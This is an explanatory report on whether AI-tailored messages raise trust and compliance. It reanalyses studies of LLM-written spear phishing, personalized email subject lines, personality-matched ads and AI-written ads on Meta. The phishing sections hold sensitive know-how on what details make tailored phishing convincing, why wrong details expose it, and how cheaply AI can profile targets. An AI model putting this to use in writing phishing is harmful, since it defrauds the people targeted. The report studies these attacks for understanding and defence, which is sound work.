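# Personalization and perceived exclusivity in AI-generated persuasion: effects on trust and compliance

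## What do personalization, exclusivity, trust and compliance mean here?

Personalized persuasion means fitting a message to its recipient in order to change what that person thinks or does. Salespeople, charities, political campaigns and fraudsters have long done this. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made it cheap to write a separate message for every recipient, according to Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026). A sender can also tell recipients that hardly anyone else is getting an offer or a piece of information. Researchers have tested whether either tactic makes people trust a message more or comply with its request, but their experiments often change several things at once. An invented example helps to keep those things apart.

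Suppose an adult education centre wants Ines, a hospital nurse, to sign up for a pottery course. Last year she wrote on a form for the centre that she works weekday evenings. The centre could send her any of four emails.

| Version | Text of the email |
|---|---|
| Generic | Our six-week pottery course for beginners starts in March, with classes on Tuesday evenings or Saturday mornings. Reply to book a place. |
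| Tailored | Our six-week pottery course for beginners starts in March, with classes on Saturday mornings, so your weekday evenings stay free. Reply to book a place. |
| Generic, with "chosen for you" | We chose this course for you. (The generic text follows.) |
| Generic, with "only ten people" | This course is open to only ten people. (The generic text follows.) |

The tailored email uses *personalization*, or tailoring, because the centre changed the content to fit a fact about Ines. If the centre had used a demographic, political or psychological profile (her age, her party, how outgoing she is), the usual term would be *microtargeting*, which is used mostly for political messages. The "chosen for you" email makes a *claim of tailoring*, which may be false, since the rest of the text is the same for everyone. *Perceived personalization* is Ines's belief that somebody made the message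 for her, whether or not anyone did. She might believe this of the generic email if she happened to be looking for a pottery class, and fail to notice the tailoring in the tailored one. The last email is meant to create *perceived exclusivity*, her belief that the course is open to her and few others.

To learn what tailoring adds, the centre needs to compare the tailored email with another message. The generic email can serve as a *generic control* if it is equally well written, because a polished email will beat a clumsy one whether or not it is tailored to Ines. A stricter comparison is a *mismatched control*, a message that fits someone else's profile. For example, Ines might receive an email praising the weekday classes, written for a retired man who keeps his weekends for his grandchildren. If that email worked as well on her as her own did, the fit between message and person could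 not explain the effect.

Criminals can use these techniques too. *Spear phishing* uses a fraudulent message written for a particular person, such as an email that appears to come from the centre, mentions Ines's shifts and links to a page that steals her password. Ordinary phishing sends one message to many people.

### Ways of personalizing a message

The most useful map of the tactics comes from health communication. Hawkins, Kreuter and colleagues (2008), in *Understanding tailoring in communicating about health*, use "tailoring" for any method of individualizing a communication in the hope of a larger effect, and they divide it into personalization, feedback and content matching. Their "personalization" is narrower than the everyday word. It covers only the ways of conveying that a message is for *you*, and it has three tactics:

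- **Identification** recognizes the recipient, by name, picture or birthday. "Dear Ines" is enough.
- **Contextualization** frames the message in a setting that means something to the recipient. Maslowska, Smit and van den Putte (2011), in *Examining the (in)effectiveness of personalized communication*, give the examples of a reader's home town or role as a student. For Ines it might be a line about working with clay after a week on the ward.
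- **Raising expectation** is the open claim of customization, as in "This offer is just for you!"

Feedback gives people information about themselves. It can report what the sender knows ("you work on weekday evenings"), compare the recipient with others, or evaluate the recipient. Content matching means choosing content that addresses whatever is keeping the recipient from the behaviour the sender wants, such as the Saturday class in the tailored email. *Understanding the utility and application of tailoring messages about health*, a summary of the Hawkins framework by the CDC, the US public health agency, includes a sample message that combines all of these strategies. The message says it draws on information a parent provided, repeats the parent's worries about time and injury, and offers ways around both.

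Personalization in the narrow sense mostly helps get a message read and thought about, while feedback and content matching bear more on the beliefs and skills behind the behaviour. *Clarifying the Concepts of Personalization and Tailoring of eHealth Technologies* similarly distinguishes telling people that information is relevant to them ("This information is relevant to mothers") from supplying relevant information, such as giving arguments for eating fruit only to people who have said they eat none. Telling people that information is relevant is far easier, because raising expectation requires no knowledge of the recipient and identification requires only a mailing list. Content matching requires real information about the recipient, who may never notice the matching.

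Most research on AI uses "personalization" in the wide sense, for any of these strategies, and this report does the same. It therefore helps to check which strategy each study used. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) point out in *Personalized to Persuade* that many experiments which tailor messages to demographic facts actually test contextualization, which changes the background details but keeps the same persuasive goal. Their own chatbot announced that it would explain things in terms of the participant's background and then did. Participants therefore got both contextualized content and an open cue that it was tailored. Studies often combine the two, which is one reason to ask recipients what they noticed. Maslowska and colleagues did this with a ten-item questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether readers thought the newsletter "was created especially for you". Without such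 a check, an experimenter cannot tell whether anyone saw the tailoring or believed the label.

### Exclusivity and scarcity

Exclusivity has had less attention. In *The Nature of Exclusivity*, Upshaw, Amyx and Hardy (2017) write that marketing researchers have rarely studied it as a separate concept and have made few, if any, attempts to define it. It is hard to define partly because at least three different things can be exclusive.

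The offer itself can be exclusive. *Benefitting a few at the expense of many?* concerns promotions that firms give to selected customers and withhold from the rest. The centre would be making such an offer if it picked ten people and turned everyone else away.

Information can also be exclusive. Commodity theory, which the psychologist T. C. Brock proposed in 1968, holds that people value a useful, transferable thing more when it is less available. Brock was mainly thinking of messages. *Scarcity and consumer choice behavior* (Verhallen, 1982) lists several hypotheses, including that a message will have more effect when the recipient thinks few of its potential recipients got it, when few other sources could have supplied it, and when the sender restricts passing it on. For example, the centre might tell Ines in confidence that a famous potter will teach the March course. Anyone can enrol,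 but she has information that other people do not.

The third is the group of people whom the sender notifies. Lee and Kim (2022), in *How special am I?*, call this "notification exclusivity" and separate it from whether the offer itself is personalized. Most earlier work on targeted promotions had treated the two as one, but they can vary independently. A supermarket can send a million customers a million different coupons, or send ten customers the same coupon. Notifying a small group also differs from sharing secret information, although the two often go together. The centre could email ten people about a course that has been on its website for weeks.

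*Scarcity* is a limit on quantity or time, and it can apply to an offer that is open to everyone. A course with ten places, first come first served, is scarce but not exclusive. A course only for hospital staff excludes the rest of the town, but it isn't scarce if it has room for all the staff. Marketers blur the two, and so do some definitions; Upshaw and colleagues write that exclusivity carries connotations of scarcity. *On the Strategic Use of Product Scarcity in Marketing*, by Hamilton and Hosany, treats perceived exclusivity as a possible effect of scarcity, which leaves room for scarcity to work in other ways, such as by making people hurry. In the fourth email to Ines, "open to only ten people" could mean ten places for whoever replies first or ten people on a guest list. If the email brought in more bookings, the centre would not know which reading had caused the increase.

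### Persuasion, trust, reliance and compliance

*Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues of studies made public between January 2022 and October 2025, defines persuasion as any intentional attempt to change attitudes, beliefs or behaviour, which makes compliance one of its outcomes. That definition is reasonable for choosing which studies to survey, but narrower terms are better for comparing effects. Here, *persuasion* means a change in attitude or belief that a message causes. *Compliance* is doing what the message asks, such as clicking, buying, donating or replying to book a place. *Trust* is the recipient's judgement that the source is honest and competent, which researchers usually measure with rating scales. *Reliance* is following a source's advice in a decision, whether or not the recipient reports trusting it.

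Persuasion, compliance, trust and reliance do not always occur together. Ines may be persuaded by the email that pottery would do her good but not comply, because she cannot afford the class. She may book without changing her mind, because a colleague is going. She may think the centre entirely honest and have no interest in pottery. And if a chatbot on the centre's website recommends the beginners' class over the intermediate one, she may rely on its advice because she has nothing else to go on, even though she considers it only moderately trustworthy. Yazan and colleagues measure persuasion and reliance separately, using shifts in participants' confidence in an expert assessment for persuasion and changes in their decisions for reliance.

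Trust plausibly contributes to the others, and theories of automation treat it as the attitude that connects people's beliefs about a system with their willingness to rely on it. But that doesn't make one a valid measure of another. Phishing is the clearest example. Someone who clicks on an email faked to look as if it came from the centre has complied with a fraudster, but any trust involved was trust in the centre. She may equally have clicked out of curiosity or haste, without judging the sender at all.

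### Two accounts of how people respond

Many tailoring studies explain their predictions with the *elaboration likelihood model*, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo published in 1981. "Elaboration" means thinking about the content of a message. Earlier theories had trouble explaining persuasion that happens when people are hardly thinking. Petty and Briñol's *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion* explains that, in this model, persuasion can occur with much thought or little, through different processes and with different consequences. People who have the motivation and ability to think weigh the arguments (the central route), and the attitudes they form tend to last. People who lack either rely on simple cues, such as a familiar name or an expert's title (the peripheral route), and the change tends to fade. Tailoring could work by either route. A remark about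 Saturday classes might make Ines read closely because the message concerns her, which would help a good argument and expose a weak one, or "chosen for you" might sway her as a cue while she skims. The usual complaint against the model is that it is too flexible, since the same feature can act as an argument, a cue or a source of bias depending on how hard the person is thinking. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* notes that this makes the theory hard to falsify. A rival account holds that the two routes are a single process that handles both easy and hard information. An experiment that finds tailoring effective therefore doesn't show how it works unless it also varies the strength of the arguments or measures people's thinking.

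A second idea, persuasion knowledge, gives reasons to expect the tactics to fail. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, observed that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) defines persuasion knowledge as familiarity with common marketing tactics, together with assumptions about what marketers hope to gain from them. Ines has seen "chosen for you" in many emails and may discount it automatically. Worse for the centre, the phrase may alert her that someone is trying to persuade her and make her suspicious of the rest of the message. Accurate tailoring can also backfire, because a detail she doesn't remember sharing may make her wonder how the sender got it. People who recognize a tactic don't always resist it, though, because they use persuasion knowledge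 to pursue their own goals. A shopper who understands why a store is offering a discount may still be glad to take it.

### Reading the numbers

Studies of compliance usually report a rate. If the centre sends the generic email to 1,000 people and 40 click a link, the click rate is 4%. If it sends the tailored email to another 1,000 people, chosen at random from the same list, and 100 click, the rate is 10%. Dividing clicks by the number of emails opened gives a higher rate than dividing by the number sent, so rates from studies that divide differently are not comparable.

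A click rate that goes from 4% to 10% has risen by 6 *percentage points*, meaning that 6 more people clicked out of every 100. In relative terms, it has risen by 150%, to two and a half times what it was. Both figures are correct, but advertisers like the relative one, which can make a small effect look large. A rise from 0.04% to 0.10% is also a rise of 150%, but it means only 6 extra clicks in 10,000 emails.

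Many papers report an *odds ratio* instead, because the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes produces one. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it does not. The odds of a click were 40/960, or about 0.042, for the generic email and 100/900, or about 0.111, for the tailored one. The odds ratio is the second figure divided by the first, or about 2.67. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. People were 2.5 times as likely to click with the tailored email, slightly less than the odds ratio of 2.67, and this gap grows as the outcome becomes more common. If the generic email's click rate were 50%, an odds ratio of 2.67 would put the tailored email's rate at about 73%, which is 23 percentage points higher but less than 1.5 times as high. Readers therefore need the control group's rate to judge what an odds ratio means in practice.

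The precision of the estimate also depends on sample size. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around the 6-point difference (a range of values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about 4 to 8 points. With 100 people in each group and the same two rates, it runs from about −1 to 13 points, so the centre could not rule out that tailoring had no effect.

Attitude studies often have people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 and report the average change in points, sometimes called percentage points. An average shift of 6 points could mean that everyone moved by 6, or that one person in ten moved by 60 and the rest didn't move, so it shouldn't be read as 6% of people changing their minds.

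## Do people click more often on phishing emails tailored to them?

People usually do click more often on phishing emails tailored to them, but tailoring probably explains less of the increase than the best-known figures suggest. Phishing is one of the few areas where researchers can study the question on a large scale, because many employers send their staff harmless fake phishing emails as training. A researcher who writes some of those emails can count how many people click the link in each version, which measures compliance but not trust.

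The main evidence is a field trial with 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, described in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, USENIX Security Symposium, August 2026). The trial was part of the university's regular phishing training. A week before the emails started, staff received notice that a test was coming at some point and advice to delete anything suspicious.

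The researchers searched the web for each person's email address and found public information about 4,010 people and none about the other 3,731. They sent those 3,731 people a generic email, randomly assigning each person one written by a human or one written by AI. From the 4,010, they drew 100 people at random, and a senior researcher tailored an email to each of them by hand. An AI system wrote short profiles of the other 3,910. The researchers split these people into three groups of roughly equal size by profile length, and drew 200 from each group at random to receive a generic email. The remaining 3,310 people got an email that AI had tailored to their profile.

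| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Clicks as a share of delivered emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored by AI | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Tailored by a human | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a human | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues give the click rate for the AI-tailored emails as 10.0% of emails sent, while their other three rates, like those in the table, are shares of emails delivered. The two measures differ little, and by either one the AI-tailored emails got well over twice as many clicks as the generic ones. The researchers conclude that AI tailoring "almost triples the click rate".

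### Comparing people who had public profiles

That conclusion comes from comparing different kinds of people. Everyone who got a tailored email had some public information online, while most people who got a generic email had none. People without public information may have been harder to reach by any email. About 83% of the generic emails sent to them arrived, compared with 91% of those sent to people with public information, and nobody may have been reading some of the mailboxes that accepted one. People with public information also clicked more often on the same generic emails (5.9% compared with 3.6%).

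Fortunately, the trial contains a fairer comparison. The 600 people with profiles who got a generic email did so by random draw, so they should resemble the people who got a tailored one. An appendix to the paper gives their clicks:

- AI-tailored email: 330 clicks from 3,177 delivered (10.4%)
- AI-written generic email, people with profiles only: 18 from 264 (6.8%)
- Human-written generic email, people with profiles only: 14 from 283 (4.9%)

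Among people with profiles, the tailored emails got about 1.5 times as many clicks as the AI-written generic email and about 2.1 times as many as the human-written one, by this report's calculation. Czybik and colleagues give a ratio of 2.74. They divide the click rate for all tailored emails (354 of 3,276), including the 100 that a human wrote, by the rate for all generic emails (144 of 3,653), including those sent to people without profiles.

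The new ratios are imprecise because few people with profiles got a generic email. With only 18 clicks on the AI-written generic email, the 95% confidence interval around the ratio of 1.5 runs from just under 1 to about 2.4. For the human-written one, the interval around 2.1 runs from about 1.2 to 3.5. Combining the two generic emails gives a ratio of about 1.8 (95% interval 1.2 to 2.5), and a click rate 4.5 percentage points higher for the tailored emails (2.3 to 6.8). The AI-tailored emails very likely got more clicks from these people than the generic emails, but probably not three times as many.

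### Topic and sender

Even among people with profiles, the emails differed in more than tailoring. The human-written generic email was a password notice, much like ones the university had used in earlier training. The AI-written generic email invited staff to take part in a survey. The tailored emails were mostly about academic life, such as conferences and collaborations, and an AI model chose an invented sender to suit each recipient. University staff may find an email about a conference more interesting than one about a password, whether or not it is tailored to them. In 2024, two tests at the same university with generic password emails had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%, so the rate can vary by 1.7 points without any tailoring.

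A mismatched control, such as sending chemists emails written for historians, would have helped show why clicks increased. If chemists had clicked on those emails as often as on ones written for chemists, the academic subject matter would have explained the increase, rather than the fit between email and person.

The way the emails were written put the tailored ones at a disadvantage. GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, wrote three candidates for the generic email, and the researchers picked the most suitable. Much smaller models, run on the researchers' own computer, wrote the tailored emails, and nobody improved the text before it was sent. The trial may therefore understate the effect of tailoring by a better model. Czybik and colleagues regard their result as a lower bound for this reason and because staff knew a test was coming.

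The apparent sender alone can greatly affect how many people fall for a phishing message. For *Social Phishing* (2005, final version 2007), Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues collected lists of Indiana University students' friends from social networking sites, then tested the students. According to *Phishing Studies*, a summary by the security researcher Bruce Schneier, all the students got the same short message with a link to a site that asked for their university username and password. The message seemed to come from a friend for some students and from a stranger at the university for others. When it seemed to come from a friend, 72% of students (349 of 487) entered their details, compared with 16% (15 of 94) when it seemed to come from a stranger.

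These numbers, which researchers still cite as evidence that personalized phishing works, come from an experiment that personalized only the sender's name. Each message appeared to come from one of the student's friends, but the text did not change. The results are therefore good evidence about the effect of a familiar sender and very weak evidence about tailored text. The experiment also measured whether students handed over a password, which is more serious than a click.

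An untailored message can also suit its recipient by chance. Benenson, Gassmann and Landwirth sent more than 1,200 students a message from an invented person with a link to nonexistent party photographs. In their summary of the results, reproduced in Schneier's *Spear Phishing Attacks* (2017), 34% of the people asked why they had clicked cited curiosity, 27% said the message fitted what they were expecting, and 16% thought they might know the sender. The message presumably fitted some students because they had been to a party. A sender who writes to enough people will reach some for whom a generic message looks personal, which is one reason generic phishing gets clicks.

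### More information about a person did not mean more clicks

At Braunschweig, having more information about a person did not make tailored emails more effective, although it ought to if tailoring works by fitting the email to the person. People with the longest profiles clicked on 6.3% of the tailored emails they received, about half the rate of everyone else. The table compares their clicks with those of people with similar profiles who got a generic email, combining the AI-written and human-written versions.

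| Length of profile | Tailored by AI | Generic |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |
| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) |
| Long | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |

Tailoring roughly doubled the click rate for people with short or medium profiles, but seems to have added almost nothing for people with long profiles. This doesn't seem to be because people with a large public presence are more careful with email, since they clicked on the generic emails almost as often as the others did. However, the people with long profiles who received generic emails clicked only ten times in total, so the data are also compatible with a doubling for people with long profiles too.

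Czybik and colleagues looked for the cause in the text of the emails. They compared the words in each profile with those on the web pages behind it, and the words in each email with those in the profile. When the models had a lot of material, they paraphrased more and drifted further from the facts, which the researchers thought made the emails less concrete and less convincing. The measurements support this only weakly. The typical email to someone with a long profile reused 17% of the profile's words, compared with 18% for the other two groups, a tiny difference given that the click rate halved. The models also paraphrased much more when writing the medium profiles than the short ones, yet people with medium profiles clicked about as often as people with short ones.

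Another possibility is that the people with the longest profiles were mostly established academics. They may get so many unsolicited conference invitations that they ignore them, or know their field well enough to see that something is off. The researchers could not test this because they collected clicks anonymously and had no information on anyone's age or position. They invited everyone who clicked to fill in a questionnaire, but only 19 of the 498 completed it.

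### Tailoring to a group or to a person

A smaller experiment by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, mainly tested whether AI could match human experts, but it also bears on how personal a phishing email has to be to get clicks. They recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists around universities and randomly assigned them to four groups of about 25.

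| Group | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Control (adapted from ordinary spam) | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Tailored by AI without human help | 54% |
| Tailored by AI, with a human checking and editing | 56% |

These percentages correspond to 3 clicks in the control group and 13 or 14 in each of the others. The rates are far higher than at Braunschweig, where the staff were expecting a phishing test. This is probably because the participants here had signed up for a study of "targeted marketing emails" and had told the researchers their university and field of work, so they were more or less expecting an email about research in their field.

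The jump from 12% to 54% does not measure the effect of tailoring alone, because the control was far from an equally well-written generic email. It began as real spam, which the researchers toned down until email filters let it through. The other emails were better written, had more believable senders and made more attractive offers, and their writers deliberately used established persuasion techniques.

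The comparison between the human experts and the AI is more informative. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), everyone in the human-expert group got the same email. It offered research work to students from any field and mentioned a deadline and a limited number of places. The researchers call this email "semi-personalized" because it relied on knowing that the recipients were students or researchers. The AI system searched the web for each recipient's projects, interests and colleagues. It found accurate and sufficient information in 88% of cases and the wrong person in 4%.

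So one email for the whole group got as many clicks as emails that AI had written for each person. Once a sender knows what sort of people the recipients are, further detail may add little. Or the AI's extra knowledge may have made up for weaker writing. The groups were also so small that the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between the two click rates runs from about 28 percentage points in favour of the human experts to about 27 in favour of the AI.

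Recipients did notice the individual details. Heiding and colleagues asked everyone to explain in their own words why they had or had not clicked. About 40% of the answers in the two AI groups mentioned personalization as a reason for trusting the email, compared with about 20% in the human-expert group and none in the control group. However, there was no visible increase in clicks in the AI groups over the human-expert group.

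The Braunschweig trial seems to point the other way. Emails that a human had tailored to individuals got the highest click rate, more than twice that of the AI-tailored emails. The human writer had the same information and list of invented senders as the AI, and spent seven minutes on each person. Czybik and colleagues take this result as a sign of what better models could achieve. However, a single researcher with expertise in phishing wrote all 100 emails, while the human-written generic email was an adapted training template. Comparing the two therefore mixes the benefit of tailoring with the skill of the writer. To isolate the effect of tailoring, the same researcher would also have had to write the best possible generic email for similar people.

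A Utrecht University thesis, *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, used a simulated phishing campaign at a professional services firm to compare emails that AI tailored to the recipient's organization with emails it tailored to the individual. The tailored emails had a higher click rate than generic emails from earlier campaigns, and a larger share of people completed the requested action. The earlier emails are a weak baseline, since other things may have changed between campaigns. More surprisingly, tailoring to the organization got more people to complete the action than tailoring to the individual. The thesis suggests that a very personal email may make some recipients suspicious.

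### Why wrong details backfire

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) studied which details make phishing emails more or less effective. They recruited 180 working adults in the United States and asked each for some facts about their job. GPT-4o then wrote eight phishing emails for each person, two at each of four levels of detail. The lowest level used only the name of the workplace. The second added the person's name and job title, the third added their responsibilities, and the highest added a coworker and a project they shared. Participants rated how convincing each email was from 0 to 100 and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it. The study produced 1,436 usable ratings.

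| Information in the email | Average rating | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Plus name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Plus responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Plus coworker and shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Ratings rose by about 2.4 points per level. The share of people who would open the link was clearly higher at the top level than at the bottom, 43.0% compared with 31.9%. At the two middle levels, the increase was too uncertain to distinguish from no change. Francia and colleagues also report an odds ratio of 2.29 between the top and bottom levels, but the raw percentages give only about 1.6. The larger number comes from a statistical model that estimates the change for a given person, which is higher than the change across a whole group when people differ a lot in how readily they click.

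The participants did not click on anything. They judged the emails in a survey that included no genuine messages, and they knew that every email was fake and written by AI. The percentages therefore cannot predict what would happen in a real inbox. The study is better suited to comparing the four levels of personalization, since each participant judged all of them. However, even the lowest level named the person's workplace, so the study did not include a fully generic email.

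Its most useful evidence is each participant's explanation of what was and was not convincing about the emails they had rated highest and lowest. Participants mentioned personalization or relevance 329 times, and about a third of those comments (109) were negative. Sometimes a detail was wrong. One person got an email about lesson plans and commented, "I don't do lesson plans". Another got an email that mentioned an events team, but their workplace didn't have one. Other emails referred to a project or a conference so vaguely that the reference looked like a guess.

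A generic email makes few claims that its reader can check, while each personal detail adds a claim about something the reader knows far better than the sender. A correct detail suggests that the sender belongs to the reader's world, but a wrong one can expose the whole email. If a fraudster wrote to Ines, the nurse in the earlier example, about her free weekday evenings instead of using a safer generic greeting like "Dear colleague", she would know at once that the sender had never seen her rota.

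Correct details did not make up for other oddities in an email. Participants often objected to what an email asked them to do, especially if it wanted a password or a sensitive document. Of 62 comments on whether such a request would normally come by email, 58 were negative, for example because colleagues would have used a chat program or the phone. An email written by a model with access to someone's job title and current project may still not match how people in that office communicate.

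Tailoring may also make people less likely to report phishing emails, an effect that click rates do not measure. Among participants who would not open the link, the share who would report the email fell from 37% at the lowest level of detail to 28% at the highest, while the share who would just delete it rose from 14% to 20%. If people behave this way at work, security teams would receive fewer reports of tailored attacks, including those that fail.

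How often an AI system gets the details wrong depends on the information it starts with. Participants in the survey gave the model correct facts about themselves, but an attacker usually has to find those facts. Maroni (2026), in *Artificial Scams*, a master's thesis from the Politecnico di Milano, describes a system that started with only an email address. In tests on people whose identities were known, it found the right name only about half the time. Maroni then sent tailored emails to 28 students and compared them with 28 others who got a generic phishing email. The tailored emails had a substantially higher click rate, and they did better when they had the right name and a relevant topic. But the two groups were not comparable, because those who got tailored emails had volunteered through courses on cybersecurity and machine learning, while the university's IT department supplied the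 others from its own training campaign. The results for names and topics also rest on very few clicks, since only 28 people got tailored emails.

### Emails based on social media posts

Most of these systems relied on professional information, such as staff pages and job titles. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) used more personal material, collecting public Instagram posts from 200 people. They had five AI models write nearly 18,000 emails based on the interests, relationships, moods and events in those posts. They estimate that 10 to 15 posts per person are enough, because later posts add little new information. But a typical email used only one or two facts about the person, and the model invented most of the other names and places.

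For ethical reasons, the researchers recruited 70 strangers online to rate emails, rather than sending the AI-written ones to the people they were about. Half rated the AI-written emails, half rated real phishing emails from an industry database, and both groups also saw some ordinary business emails. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most suspicious, the AI-written emails averaged 2.75 and the real phishing emails 4.44.

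Tailoring is only one possible reason for this large difference. The comparison emails were real phishing attempts, many of them badly written. AI models that the researchers used to judge the text rated almost all the AI-written emails as natural English, but only 51% of the real phishing emails. An equally fluent generic email might also have seemed far less suspicious than the typical scam. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues argue that the social media material explains most of the advantage, since the AI-written emails were furthest ahead on personalization and on the credibility of the sender. But this does not show which difference between the emails made people less suspicious.

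The ratings of the ordinary business emails are another reason for caution. People who saw the AI-written phishing emails rated the genuine business emails as more suspicious on average (3.11) than the phishing (2.75). An office email can look strange to an outsider who lacks the context, while a fluent email that includes its own explanation looks fine. Participants judged whether an email would seem plausible to somebody, but they could not tell whether the details were true, so the study could not pick up the kind of mistake that gave emails away to the workers in the survey by Francia and colleagues. Among the AI-written emails, those that readers found more personal tended to seem less suspicious (a correlation of −0.49 across 35 emails). This too could have other causes, since the researchers did not vary personalization separately from the type of scam. The emails rated most suspicious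 were mainly threats, romantic approaches and offers of something in exchange for information, which people may distrust however well the sender knows them.

### The cost of a tailored email

Tailoring used to be worth a criminal's time only for valuable targets, because someone had to research each victim. Heiding and colleagues took about 34 minutes per person when they did the work by hand for four people. Their AI system did it for roughly 4 cents in fees to model providers. Czybik and colleagues reported a cost of just under 3 cents per email, or about $120 for 4,010 people, mostly for computing time. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues reported less than half a cent per email, counting only the writing.

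At these prices, an attacker can accept a lower success rate. The human writer at Braunschweig got 24 clicks from nearly 12 hours of work. The AI's click rate was less than half the human's, but it got 330 clicks because it wrote to 33 times as many people. Heiding and colleagues calculate that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable for large campaigns. That estimate depends heavily on how often a click leads to a payment. They could not observe this, so they used conversion rates from ordinary online marketing.

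Generic emails are even cheaper, so an attacker cares about the cost of each extra click. Tailoring emails to 100 people at 3 cents each costs about $3. If this brings in the 4.5 extra clicks estimated above for people with public profiles, each extra click costs about 67 cents. For people with long profiles, tailoring gained less than one click per hundred emails, so each extra click would cost more than $3, and it is unclear from the data whether tailoring increased clicks at all.

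## Do tailored advertisements and donation appeals change what people do?

Tailored advertisements and donation appeals sometimes get more people to act, but the gains are usually small, and a good generic message often does as well. Like phishers, advertisers and charities weigh a tiny cost per message against a few extra responses. They can run much larger experiments than phishers, because they can email millions of people openly.

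### A name in the subject line

The best-known of these experiments tested one of the cheapest tactics, putting the recipient's name in the subject line of an email. Navdeep Sahni, Christian Wheeler and Pradeep Chintagunta (2018) worked with an online test-preparation company, which did this in a randomly chosen portion of its marketing emails.

| Outcome | Without name | With name |
|---|---|---|
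| Opened the email | 9.05% | 10.80% |
| Became a sales lead | 0.39% | 0.51% |
| Unsubscribed | 1.2% | 1.0% |

Adding recipients' names to email subject lines raised sales leads by 31%, or 12 extra leads for every 10,000 emails. Chicago Booth's *Open This, [NAME]! Why Personalized Email Subject Lines Work* puts the value of a lead at about $100, so the names brought in roughly $1,200 per 10,000 emails at almost no cost. The company now adds them routinely.

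The recipient's name gives no information about a test-preparation course, so it cannot have worked as an argument for buying one. The researchers considered three other explanations: the name might draw attention to the email, give people a pleasant feeling (most people think well of themselves), or suggest that the contents are relevant.

Including the recipient's name probably made people read the rest of the email more carefully. If the name had only persuaded more people to open the email, leads would have risen in proportion to opens, to about 0.47%. They rose to 0.51%, because people who opened the email were also slightly more likely to become leads when it carried their name (4.7% compared with 4.3%). The company also offered some recipients a discount, and Chicago Booth reports that the discount produced more leads only when the email was personalized. A discount can only attract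 people who read about it. If the name had just put people in a good mood, the discount should have worked in both kinds of email.

Names also increased engagement at MercadoLibre, a South American online marketplace, and at Stanford University. *We Know Who You Are Is a Profitable Pitch*, in strategy+business, describes another experiment in which the test-preparation company mentioned the recipient's employer in the body of the email and again got more leads.

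These data are from 2014, and the technique may have become less effective as marketers copied it. When an alumni club later put students' first names in the subject lines of German-language emails, opening rates did not rise. A start-up that addressed local and regional politicians by title and surname got about 12% more opens in relative terms. It is unclear whether the surname made the difference or whether politicians see fewer such emails than students do.

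### Ads matched to personality

Personality matching goes further than using someone's name because it changes the pitch itself. *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) made the idea famous. It reported three experiments with Facebook ads that reached over 3.5 million people. Earlier research had shown that people's Facebook "likes" predict their personality, so the researchers could match ads to people's extraversion or openness to experience (roughly, curiosity and a taste for new things) without a questionnaire. The largest relative increases from matching were 40% in clicks and 50% in purchases, compared with mismatched or untailored ads.

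Critics soon objected that Facebook does not show ads to people at random. An advertiser can have the platform randomly split an audience so that each person is eligible for only one version of an ad. But an algorithm then chooses which of the eligible people see that version, favouring those it predicts will respond. *The A-B Test Deception* separates these two steps and explains that the algorithm gives each ad a different mix of viewers, so comparing the ads no longer means comparing similar people.

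Suppose the adult education centre tests two ads for its pottery course. Half of the potential audience enjoys evening classes and clicks on either ad 10% of the time, while the other half clicks on either ad 2% of the time. If the platform shows the first ad to an even mix of people, 6% will click. If the second ad's wording leads the algorithm to show it to three keen people for every reluctant one, 8% will click. The centre would conclude that the second ad was more persuasive, although the difference came entirely from who saw each ad.

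*Reply to Eckles et al.*, by the researchers who ran the Facebook experiments, agrees that such algorithms can threaten field studies in general but argues that they are unlikely to explain this pattern of results. To produce it, the algorithm would have had to find better prospects for whichever ad matched the audience. That could happen if matched ads drew more early clicks, which would give the algorithm more to learn from. Matching would then still have a real effect, but the 40% and 50% figures would exaggerate its effect on any individual.

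The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) still recommends these tests to advertisers who want to predict which ad will do best on the same platform under the same conditions. They are much less useful for finding out whether tailoring persuades people.

### AI-tailored ads on a live platform

El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (2026), measured how much an ad's wording alone can change its audience. They ran ads on Meta's platforms in the United Kingdom without restricting age or gender. Every ad used the same picture and linked to the same *Guardian* travel article. The typical audience was 63% male when the ad had no text and 54% male when the text used a tone meant for women. Text that picked out details likely to interest young adults raised the share of viewers aged 18 to 24 from 41% to 49%.

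Tailoring the text to older people backfired. Over-55s made up 14% of the audience for the picture without text, and two of the three kinds of text written for them cut that share to 8%. An advertiser who used those texts without choosing an audience would have reached fewer of the people they were written for.

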